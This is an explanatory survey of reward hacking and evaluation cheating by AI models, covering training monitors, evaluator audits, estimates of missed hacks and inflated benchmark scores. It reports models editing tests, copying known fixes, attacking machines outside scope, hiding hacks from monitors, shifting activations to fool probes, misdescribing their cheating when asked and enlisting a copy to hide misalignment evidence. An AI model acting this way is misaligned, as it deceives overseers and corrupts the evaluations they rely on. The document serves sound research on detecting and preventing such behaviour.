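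*Steering RL Training* compared dropping flagged episodes with penalising them, using three training runs for each setup. When the monitor was always right, penalties cut hacking to about 0% and dropping cut it to 0.9%, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some hacking remained with dropping because the model kept replacing the test function in solutions that were correct anyway, and those episodes stayed in the training data.

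The difference grew when the monitor made mistakes. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped episodes and in one that penalised them. If a monitor wrongly drops many honest episodes, any hacks it misses have a large influence on the update because few other episodes remain. But a penalty lowers the probability of everything in a flagged response, so false alarms teach the model to avoid good code. With equally accurate monitors, dropping episodes left the models about 2.3 percentage points better at solving problems than penalising did.

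Wong and colleagues' reward scheme shows how accurate a monitor must be for a penalty to work. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. With a penalty of 3, a hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, averaging 1.25 after penalties for false alarms.

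With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. In this scheme, the two rewards are equal when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the honest success rate. That is 82.5% for tasks the model solves 35% of the time, but 99% for tasks it solves 2% of the time. The same monitor can therefore remove the incentive to hack on ordinary tasks but not on the hardest ones.

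Permission to hack has two possible aims, reducing the hacking itself and limiting the wider misalignment it can cause, and the evidence differs between them. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation protected only modestly and inconsistently against hacking once the researchers removed the instruction, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still hacked, but scored about as well on tests of wider misalignment as models that had never learned to hack, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Permission may therefore limit the wider misalignment caused by hacks that the developer failed to find, but it is a poor way to stop the hacking itself.

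Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe hacking favourably, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on these documents.

### Concealment

Penalties may also teach the model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the hack. Baker and colleagues tested this by training a less advanced model in environments where it could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. Their monitor read only the model's written reasoning. To identify real hacks independently of the monitor, they undid the model's changes to the tests and checked whether its solution still passed.

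When the monitor did not affect the reward, the model wrote openly about its hacks, and halfway through training the monitor caught nearly all of them. The researchers then changed the reward so that an episode had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The model produced more genuine solutions and hacked less, but it still hacked at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In its reasoning, the model now described sensible-looking checks of the code, and then it edited a test to make it pass.

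The change happened because the new reward gave nothing for a hack that the model announced but full reward for an unannounced one, so training favoured unannounced hacks as well as honest work. Early in training, the monitored reward produced more genuine solutions without more hacking. The researchers could tell when this stopped only because they had the separate check on the tests. To a developer relying on the monitor alone, the hacking would have seemed to disappear.

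Concealment was unusually easy in this experiment, because a monitor that also read the model's actions could have seen it editing the tests. But Wong and colleagues found evasion when monitors judged the output too. They ran each setup ten times on Qwen3-4B without written reasoning, and most runs still ended in hacking when an AI judge's verdict triggered a penalty. With the judge, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, up from 5% without a monitor, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also up from 5%. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often than hacks without them.

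Wong and colleagues also tried probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of hacking. The model first found hacks that the probe already missed. Later its activations shifted so that the probe scored them as less suspicious, even though the only information the model received from the training procedure was its reward.

These results look much worse than those of *Steering RL Training*, where a penalty based on a probe kept hacking at 0% in all three runs. This may be because that probe was trained on examples from the same environment, while the probe that failed was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from the same environment, it also suppressed hacking, but in new runs the activations still shifted in ways that lowered its scores, so the probe might not keep working.

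A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how effective it would remain during training. Artificial monitors that made mistakes at random and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher accuracy. A real monitor repeatedly misses the same kinds of hack, so a model can learn which ones get through, but it can't learn a pattern from random mistakes.

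Training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring, which Redwood Research discusses in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. At Anthropic, the same mistake exposed reasoning in 8% of the training episodes of three models. Golechha and colleagues found that misleading reasoning can appear even without a monitor. When they penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, it more often hacked while writing as if it were solving the problem.

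Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward so that it remains useful for monitoring. They used the monitor's flags only to decide which environments to repair. This puts much less pressure on the model than including the reasoning in the reward would, but repairing only the loopholes the monitor notices could still slowly favour the ones it misses. They found no evidence of this effect.

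### Early indicators

Models can learn to hack before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a model to imitate examples written by another model, and *Countdown-Code* found that hacks in just 1% of those examples were enough to teach the behaviour. It then resurfaced during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. The audit therefore includes checking apparently successful examples before a model imitates them.

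The research group EleutherAI tried to detect a growing tendency to hack while hacks were still rare. Its researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that pointed towards an exploit, measured how often an exploit followed, and weighted the result by how likely the model was to write those words unprompted. Early in training, these estimates of the exploit rate were sometimes 100,000 times too low, but their trend over the first few saved versions of the model perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that did not.

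That test was easy and had only 16 cases, and it mostly compared a model trained on examples of exploits with models trained on other data. The experiment also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The side finding that most of the earliest exploits looked accidental may be more useful to people who read transcripts. In one early version of the model, 62.5% of the exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% in a later version. A monitor that looks for stated intent would probably miss hacks early on, when they are easiest to stop.

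Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, aim to predict, before a training run starts, when hacking will appear in it. They found that the initial hacking rate was not enough to predict this, because the timing varied with the training settings and even between repeated runs. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs, and it predicted the median point at which hacking began with an error of 11.3%. They also used it to find an order and mix of training tasks that allowed training to run 96.6% longer before hacking appeared. The predictions cover only hacking that a detector can recognise, so a model that conceals its hacks could start hacking earlier than forecast.

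## How do evaluators find cheating in runs that passed, and how much do they miss?

Outside evaluators search transcripts for many of the same signs of cheating that developers look for during training, but they often cannot read the model's full reasoning. Because they test a finished model, they also cannot watch a hack spread during training. They do have the score of every run, and the easiest place to start is with scores that look implausibly good.

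### Scores that are too good

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes METR's search for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of tasks. On the first, a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench, METR's staff read the runs with unusually high scores. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the running grader for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled a function the grader needed to time it, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

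When METR found hacks among the high-scoring runs in a family of tasks, it read every run in that family. It did this for three families and found far more hacks than it had by checking only the high scorers, since many attempts to cheat had failed. On one task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

This method does not work on the second set, HCAST, because many of its tasks are marked pass or fail and no score can exceed 1. METR therefore gave the transcripts to a monitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to identify any steps where the agent cheated and estimate the probability that the cheating was intentional. Both the score rule and the monitor raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose runs for people to read. After this review, METR counted hacks in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, perhaps because the model could read the whole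 scoring function there.

The people who read the flagged runs sometimes also had trouble deciding whether a run involved cheating. In one RE-Bench task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to a set of contest problems from files that didn't contain them. METR counted this as hacking because training had probably instilled the habit, but conceded that looking for answers that don't exist might not be cheating. In other runs, only someone who knew the task and read the code closely could tell a brittle hack from a clever optimisation.

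METR also tried a way to check reasoning that a developer keeps private. It wrote a classifier that estimates the likelihood of reward hacking from the task instructions, the model's reasoning and its final output. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had sent to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 drawn at random from the rest. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it was about reward hacking.

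The pilot showed that the classifier's top flags were accurate, but it gave little evidence of what the classifier had missed. Even if a tenth of the other 2,737 queries had involved hacking, a random sample of ten would have contained no example about 35% of the time.

### Three reviewers and a rubric

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, had too many old transcripts for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system it built to search them:

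1. For each benchmark, CAISI's staff write a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and a category for anything else.
2. Three AI models each receive the rubric, the full transcript, the original score and the intended solution, such as the official fix for a bug.
3. Each reviewer model names any kind of cheating it finds, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, gives a reason and lists the relevant messages. It can also mark that the cheating led directly to the pass.
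4. The system averages the ratings and reports cases with an average of 5 or more.

People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. The results appear in Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*:

| Benchmark | How models got false passes | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
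| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds. The figures are also shares of all runs, including failures, so the share of passes that were false must be higher. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, CAISI examined one run by each of five models on each of 498 tasks and found seven false passes in those 2,490 runs. If half of the runs had passed, the share of passes that were false would be twice the share in the table.

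The high figure for CVE-Bench comes mostly from a few faulty tasks, out of 15, in which several models found loopholes. In this benchmark, a model has to exploit a specific known flaw in a server's software and prove it by causing a particular effect, such as making the server stop responding. GPT-4o passed by sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding, instead of exploiting the flaw.

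Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI reviewed for this behaviour on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that counts as the answer, and some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the test files, but the benchmark restores those files before grading. An evaluator who only wants to correct the scores can ignore such attempts, but they matter to anyone who wants to know how a model tends to behave or which loopholes models would exploit if a safeguard failed.

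CAISI developed its rubric over several rounds. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewer models that flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one, because people can remove false alarms later but won't look again at a run that no reviewer flagged. CAISI kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the rubric, and used disagreements between reviewer models to find rules that needed rewriting.

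Information about the task also helped. The reviewers had struggled to tell from a transcript whether the run had passed, so CAISI added the score. They had mistaken legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for unintended ones, and became much more reliable once they had the official write-up. Clearer rules in the instructions to the tested model reduced false alarms. One old rule for CVE-Bench banned looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the software's source code.

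### Checking every pass

A leaderboard can require evidence for every success, not only suspicious ones. After several incidents on its leaderboards, Terminal-Bench began requiring developers to submit transcripts of all passing runs, and an AI judge reads each one. A run scores 0 if the model exploited a loophole, for instance by finding the solution online. Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission if the developer altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about specific tasks. Developers can challenge a verdict, and Terminal-Bench promised to publish the judge so that they can run it before submitting.

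The incidents involved developers as well as models. One company stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, and another uploaded the benchmark's test files along with its agent, which it said was an accident. Under the new rule, much of the evidence still comes from the party that wants the high score, and a transcript contains only what the agent's software recorded. Publishing the judge lets developers catch problems early, but a dishonest developer could use it to find out which hacks go undetected.

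A yes-or-no verdict can hide the difference between trying to cheat and getting a false pass. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, audited all 1,300 of its runs with a judge that gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores about 0, and a first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file or probing the grader, scores about 0.3. Runs score 0.85 or more when the submitted work itself contains a deliberate way around the grader. Evaluators can use the high scores to correct results and the middle range to study attempts.

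Some of the checking needs no judgement. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that tries to trace each value in a correct answer to a command the agent ran, a file or prompt it read, or text it typed itself. A number the agent typed without calculating it is suspicious even when it is right. The program also searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying, and sends an AI judge only the values whose origin remains unclear. This method suits tasks whose answers are numbers or strings. It would be much harder to apply to a large piece of software, where the agent is supposed to type most of the result.

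### Patterns across many transcripts

All of these judges read one transcript at a time, so they can miss a pattern that appears only across many. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, present Meerkat, a tool that searches whole collections. It first groups similar transcripts into clusters, and those into larger ones. An AI agent then receives a plain-language description of the forbidden behaviour and explores the collection, opening transcripts in suspicious clusters and comparing them with their neighbours. The agent scores each transcript and lists the sets of transcripts that together show a violation.

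The tool's most striking find was in the top entry on Terminal-Bench, an agent called ForgeCode with a pass rate of 81.8%. ForgeCode's software loaded a file named `AGENTS.md` into the agent's instructions before each task. Developers often use such files for general guidance, so a single transcript that mentions one looks ordinary. But 110 of ForgeCode's 364 passing transcripts referred to these files or to "project guidelines", and the files were not part of the benchmark. For at least two tasks, the file contained the exact answer. In one, the agent researched the question, found a different answer in the file, submitted the file's answer, and then "verified" it against the same file.

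Stein and colleagues confirmed nine cheating transcripts. To estimate the effect on the ranking, they replaced all of ForgeCode's results that mentioned the file with those of the next-best entry using the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell to 71.7%, and it dropped from first place to 14th. This probably overstates the effect, because in many runs the file seems to have held only ordinary advice, such as installation instructions. In about 900 passing transcripts from six other entries, Meerkat found one failed attempt to cheat.

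Stein and colleagues disagree with Terminal-Bench about where the answers came from. Terminal-Bench says that the agent downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the file, and it changed the scores of those runs to 0. Stein and colleagues believe that the developer supplied the answers, and they quote a file that described an earlier failed run and named the answer the grader had expected.

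Meerkat also found 16 false passes among 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, which Stein and colleagues describe as nearly four times what earlier audits had found. CAISI had reported four, or 0.3%, but its percentage is a share of all runs, not just successful ones, so the counts are easier to compare. It is unclear whether searching across transcripts explains the increase. Meerkat used Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after CAISI's review, and a stronger model might have found more cases even when reading one transcript at a time.

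Tests on labelled collections give only partial support for searching across transcripts. Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when real hacks rank above honest runs. On collections of 100 ImpossibleBench transcripts, Meerkat, which searches across transcripts, scored 0.89, and a judge reading one transcript at a time scored 0.79, both using Qwen3.5. On TRACE, another set of coding transcripts, Meerkat scored 0.48 and the judge scored 0.52. With other models, the judge was also often as good as Meerkat or slightly better on TRACE. Reading other transcripts may add little when the whole hack is visible in one.

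### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

Asking a model whether it cheated would be much less work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in July 2026, in a study of its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tasks, a model has to find a secret string in a simulated computer system, and it may hack only within a set scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the scope or against the rules as cheating, whatever the model intended. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

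AISI used an AI monitor that labelled whole runs and individual actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI describes the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks, sometimes trying several of these in one run. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI concludes that the details of each model's training matter more than capability alone. A configuration error made one task impossible, and a model working on it wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system.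 The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules. In METR's tests, o3 was more forthcoming about one plan, answering "no" all ten times it was asked whether the plan fitted the user's intentions, but it reliably defended its hacks on some other tasks. METR's question was more specific than AISI's because METR already knew about the plan. An evaluator who is still searching for hacks has to ask a more open question.

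Written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. AISI could examine it for only three of the five models, since it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The models often cheated without reasoning about it first. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before actions that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Reasoning that mentions a hack is still strong evidence of one, as in METR's pilot, but the absence of such reasoning is only weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

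AISI says that people review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It acknowledges that this review slows evaluations down and that cheating can ruin an evaluation completely, as nearly happened to METR with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute's methods had changed since an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models. In that review, AISI first read a sample of only failed runs, looking for bugs and for signs that the models could have done better. It found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, which made it look less capable than it was. Later automated scans also covered some solved tasks, but they searched for refusals and odd language rather than cheating.

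### Estimating the misses from two searches

We can roughly estimate how many hacks went undetected by using the results of METR's two methods. METR applied both the score rule and the monitor to a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People checked the flags and confirmed three hacks found by the score rule and four found by the monitor. Two of the hacks were caught by both methods, so METR knew of five in all.

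Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture. Here, the score rule caught two of the monitor's four hacks, which suggests that it catches about half of all hacks. Since it caught three in total, there were probably about six. In general, if one search finds a cases, the other finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

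a × b / m = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

So METR had probably missed about one hack. But with such small numbers, a single case changes the estimate a lot. The estimated total would have been 12 if only one hack had been on both lists, and 4 if three had been. METR concluded only that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of hacking.

The calculation also assumes that a hack found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose there are 20 hacks, 10 blatant and 10 subtle, and that each method catches 80% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each method then finds 9 on average, and about 6.5 are on both lists. The formula gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5. The evaluators would know of 11.5 hacks on average and conclude that they had missed about one, when they had missed 8 or 9. If neither method could detect subtle hacks, the estimate would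 cover only the blatant ones.

The estimate can also be too high if one method is best at finding what the other overlooks, because few cases will then be on both lists. METR's score rule, for example, finds only hacks that succeeded. If its monitor was better at spotting clumsy attempts that failed, the true total may have been below six. But both methods relied on the same kind of human review to decide which flags were real, so a hack too subtle for the reviewers would have been left off both lists, and the formula could not have accounted for it.

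Two AI judges are especially likely to share blind spots. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of cases, most of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. The judges agreed on 23 of these, but their shared verdict matched the human label on only 18. Comparing the judges' verdicts would not have revealed the other five errors. The error rate on ordinary cases is probably much lower.

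### Judges tested on known cases

A better way to measure misses is to run the check on cases where evaluators already know whether the agent cheated. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with 154 hard programming problems. Each agent's folder contained some of the tests, and the agent could edit any file in it, including those tests. The researchers kept up to ten tests per problem hidden. They looked for cheating by running the hidden tests, checking for edits to the test files, and asking AI judges to assess the submitted code. They then read the flagged cases themselves.

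The hidden tests produced both false positives and false negatives. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were hacks and three were heuristics, programs that handle some inputs properly and guess the rest. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or failed to handle an unusual input. Three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test.

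The AI judges did better on problems with clear rules. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors there, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm but missed no hacks. However, based on the published rates, the comparison included only about four real hacks on those problems. On the nine or so problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, every judge missed two or three hacks, partly because the judges could not see the tests. Code written to match a wrong test therefore looked like an honest mistake.

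These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. Gabor and colleagues read all 27 cases that at least one method had flagged or that seemed doubtful, but only spot-checked the rest and assumed they were honest. If every method missed a hack, their verdicts would therefore have counted as correct. Contest programs are also short, and a judge can usually see the whole hack in the submitted code. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the aims are more complicated.

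METR found 18 hacks in 789 GPT-5 runs and reported that a monitor missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. That means the monitor caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so only about three in ten of its flags were correct. When hacks are rare, people need to review the flags from even a fairly accurate monitor.

Cheating is harder to find in long research projects. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The transcripts have a median length of more than a million characters and a median of 264 commands, typically only one of which is a hack. In 128 transcripts, an AI model had inserted the hack into an honest run and changed the later outputs to match. In the other 41, the hacks occurred naturally. The AI models tested as monitors had to name the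 exact commands involved. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. The worst, GLM-5.2, found 33%, even though it had written the inserted hacks.

This measures how well a monitor locates a hack, which is harder than noticing that a run contains one. But every transcript contained a hack, so the benchmark cannot show how often a monitor would wrongly flag a run without one. The natural cases may also be easier than average, because Li and colleagues used another AI model to screen the transcripts for candidates, and any hack that model missed is not in the benchmark.

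Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) report the worst results, in *BenchShield*. They gave an AI judge 40 transcripts that people had labelled, along with the task and the final result. The judge missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The researchers conclude that transcripts alone do not contain enough information. In one run, an agent tampered with stored files but abandoned the attempt, and someone had to check what the grader received to see that the change never affected the result. Their own system, which records such facts while the agent works, gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right in 96% of those.

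The judge flagged honest runs more often than hacks. Missing information cannot fully explain this, because a judge without enough evidence should flag both about equally often. With 40 transcripts, the difference could be partly chance, but the judge may also have applied a different definition of a hack than the human labellers did. CAISI's rubrics include examples and intended solutions, which are meant to prevent this kind of disagreement.

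Zheng and colleagues also found that the median first successful exploit in their collection came 76% of the way through a run, after a good deal of legitimate work. A person who skims the beginning of a long transcript will usually see no cheating.

### When a clean audit is evidence

An audit that finds no cheating may mean that the passes are honest or that the check doesn't work. To tell these apart, evaluators have to run the same check on known cases of cheating, either planted or collected from earlier runs, and see how many it catches. They also have to test it on runs known to be honest, because a check that flags everything would catch every known case.

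Suppose a monitor reads every run in a set of passes, five of which are false, and its misses are independent. If it catches 90% of hacks, it will miss all five only once in 100,000 audits. If it catches 35%, as the judge in *BenchShield* did, it will miss all five 12% of the time. If it catches 5%, it will miss all five 77% of the time. When a monitor does find cheating, evaluators can also use its catch rate to estimate the total. If it catches 80% of known hacks, 40 confirmed cases suggest about 50 in all.

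The one-in-100,000 figure is too optimistic if the five false passes all use the same exploit. Real monitors tend to miss the same kinds of hack repeatedly, so one that catches 90% of hacks overall could miss all five, and the chance of a falsely clean audit is then closer to 10%. Evaluators therefore need a catch rate for each kind of hack, and testing 20 variations of one planted exploit does little to show how often a monitor catches other kinds.

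People plant the kinds of hack they already know, so a rubric written to catch models searching the web for answers could catch every planted case and still miss a model that takes them from a developer's file. Collected cases are real, but somebody had to notice them first, so they are likely to be easier to detect than the ones still hidden. ImpossibleBench doesn't depend on someone noticing the hack, because its problems are unsolvable and a pass exposes even a subtle one. But models may cheat differently on an impossible problem than on a hard one.

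Known cases also go out of date. The hacks that METR found in 2025 were mostly blatant, and the models often described them openly. METR warned that if such hacks stopped appearing, evaluators would have to check more carefully whether models had stopped cheating or had only become harder to catch. Evaluators could not tell which had happened just by confirming that a monitor still catches all the 2025 examples. They would need to test the monitor on hacks by newer models, including some that people found without its help.

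## How far do scores fall when successes are re-examined?

False passes can inflate a score by less than their number, because a model that copied a fix might have been able to write one itself. To measure the inflation, evaluators have to rerun the model with the shortcut blocked or decide how to count the runs in which it cheated.

### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

In June 2026 Cursor audited the passes on SWE-Bench Pro and then closed the shortcuts. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working at its highest effort setting and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known fix or worked one out. The auditor saw the task description and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed, so the outcome could not sway its verdict.

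In 57% of the runs, the model found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's change history, which came with the task. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

The test environment sometimes contained clues that a fix already existed. One task, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

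Cursor then reran the benchmark without the old history and with internet access limited to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Retrieved fixes had accounted for 63% of an 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. If the sealed run is representative, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. In the earlier formula's notation, cheating raises a score by c(q − p), where p is now the honest pass rate on the tasks where the model cheats. Most false passes replace honest ones when p is high, but almost all of them inflate the score when p is near zero, as on very hard tasks. The share of passes obtained by cheating is therefore a poor estimate of the inflation, and the ratio from this benchmark would not hold for a harder one.

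The 14-point drop is also the more reliable of the two results because it does not depend on the judgement of the auditor, whose error rate Jain does not report. The sealed score could still be too high, since sealing cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix that was in its training data.

The drop varied widely between models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting stayed in first place despite losing 9.1 points, but Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to eighth. Cursor had little to gain from publishing a poor result for its own product, although it promotes its own benchmark, which uses non-public code.

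*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 300 Multilingual tasks that removed only the history of later changes. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Cursor had measured a smaller loss for Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, between 1.6 and 5.1 points, even though it also restricted internet access. The two teams ran the model inside different agent software, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

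### Three time horizons for one model

METR could not rerun its tests as neatly when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and had to decide how to count the cheating. The score was a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases on how long tasks take people. For most tasks, METR estimates this length by paying skilled professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

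METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. That rule had an unusually large effect here, because METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

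| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting the cheating runs as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have done some of the tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 evidently could. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect where the curve crosses 50%, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

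The horizon is so sensitive partly because the curve is fitted to the logarithm of task length. Suppose each doubling of task length cuts a model's odds of success by 40%. If recounting some runs raised the success rate at a given length from 38% to 62%, and the slope of the curve stayed the same, the horizon would become about four times as long.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Two are also far above the 16 hours beyond which METR regards results from this set of tasks as unreliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not alter its conclusions.

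METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible. It credited OpenAI with monitoring the model's internal use, sharing incidents and not training against the model's written reasoning. But it repeated its warning from 2025 that a drop in visible misbehaviour might only mean that models had learned to hide it. This time it had a specific reason for concern, because the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

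Hidden cheating would also distort the score more than visible cheating does. Every undetected hack counts as a success, so a model that cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but hid it perfectly would have scored more than 270 hours, with no lower estimate reported alongside.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

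### Honest work that passes weak tests

Closing shortcuts does not remove passes in which the model worked honestly but the tests missed its mistakes. Such a pass is still false if the work lacks something the task required, but it is not cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, separates cheating from honest mistakes by looking at the agent's actions. It counts an action, such as editing the program that collects the results, as an exploit attempt only if the agent carried it out and the commands themselves show its purpose. Agents may reuse public code, and the benchmark's developers record ambiguous cases and false claims of success separately.

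In March 2026, METR studied passes of this second kind by having four software maintainers, who decide which changes enter their projects, review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks in three projects. METR asked the maintainers whether they would accept each change or request revisions, without telling them which changes were AI-written.

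Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

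Some of the rejected changes were false passes, because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark was never meant to test. Minor objections like these do not explain the whole gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a change had to be at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met it, but the models' scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

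False fails did little to offset this in METR's small check. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. METR did not choose these changes at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of difficult tasks on the same benchmark found many tests that were too strict.

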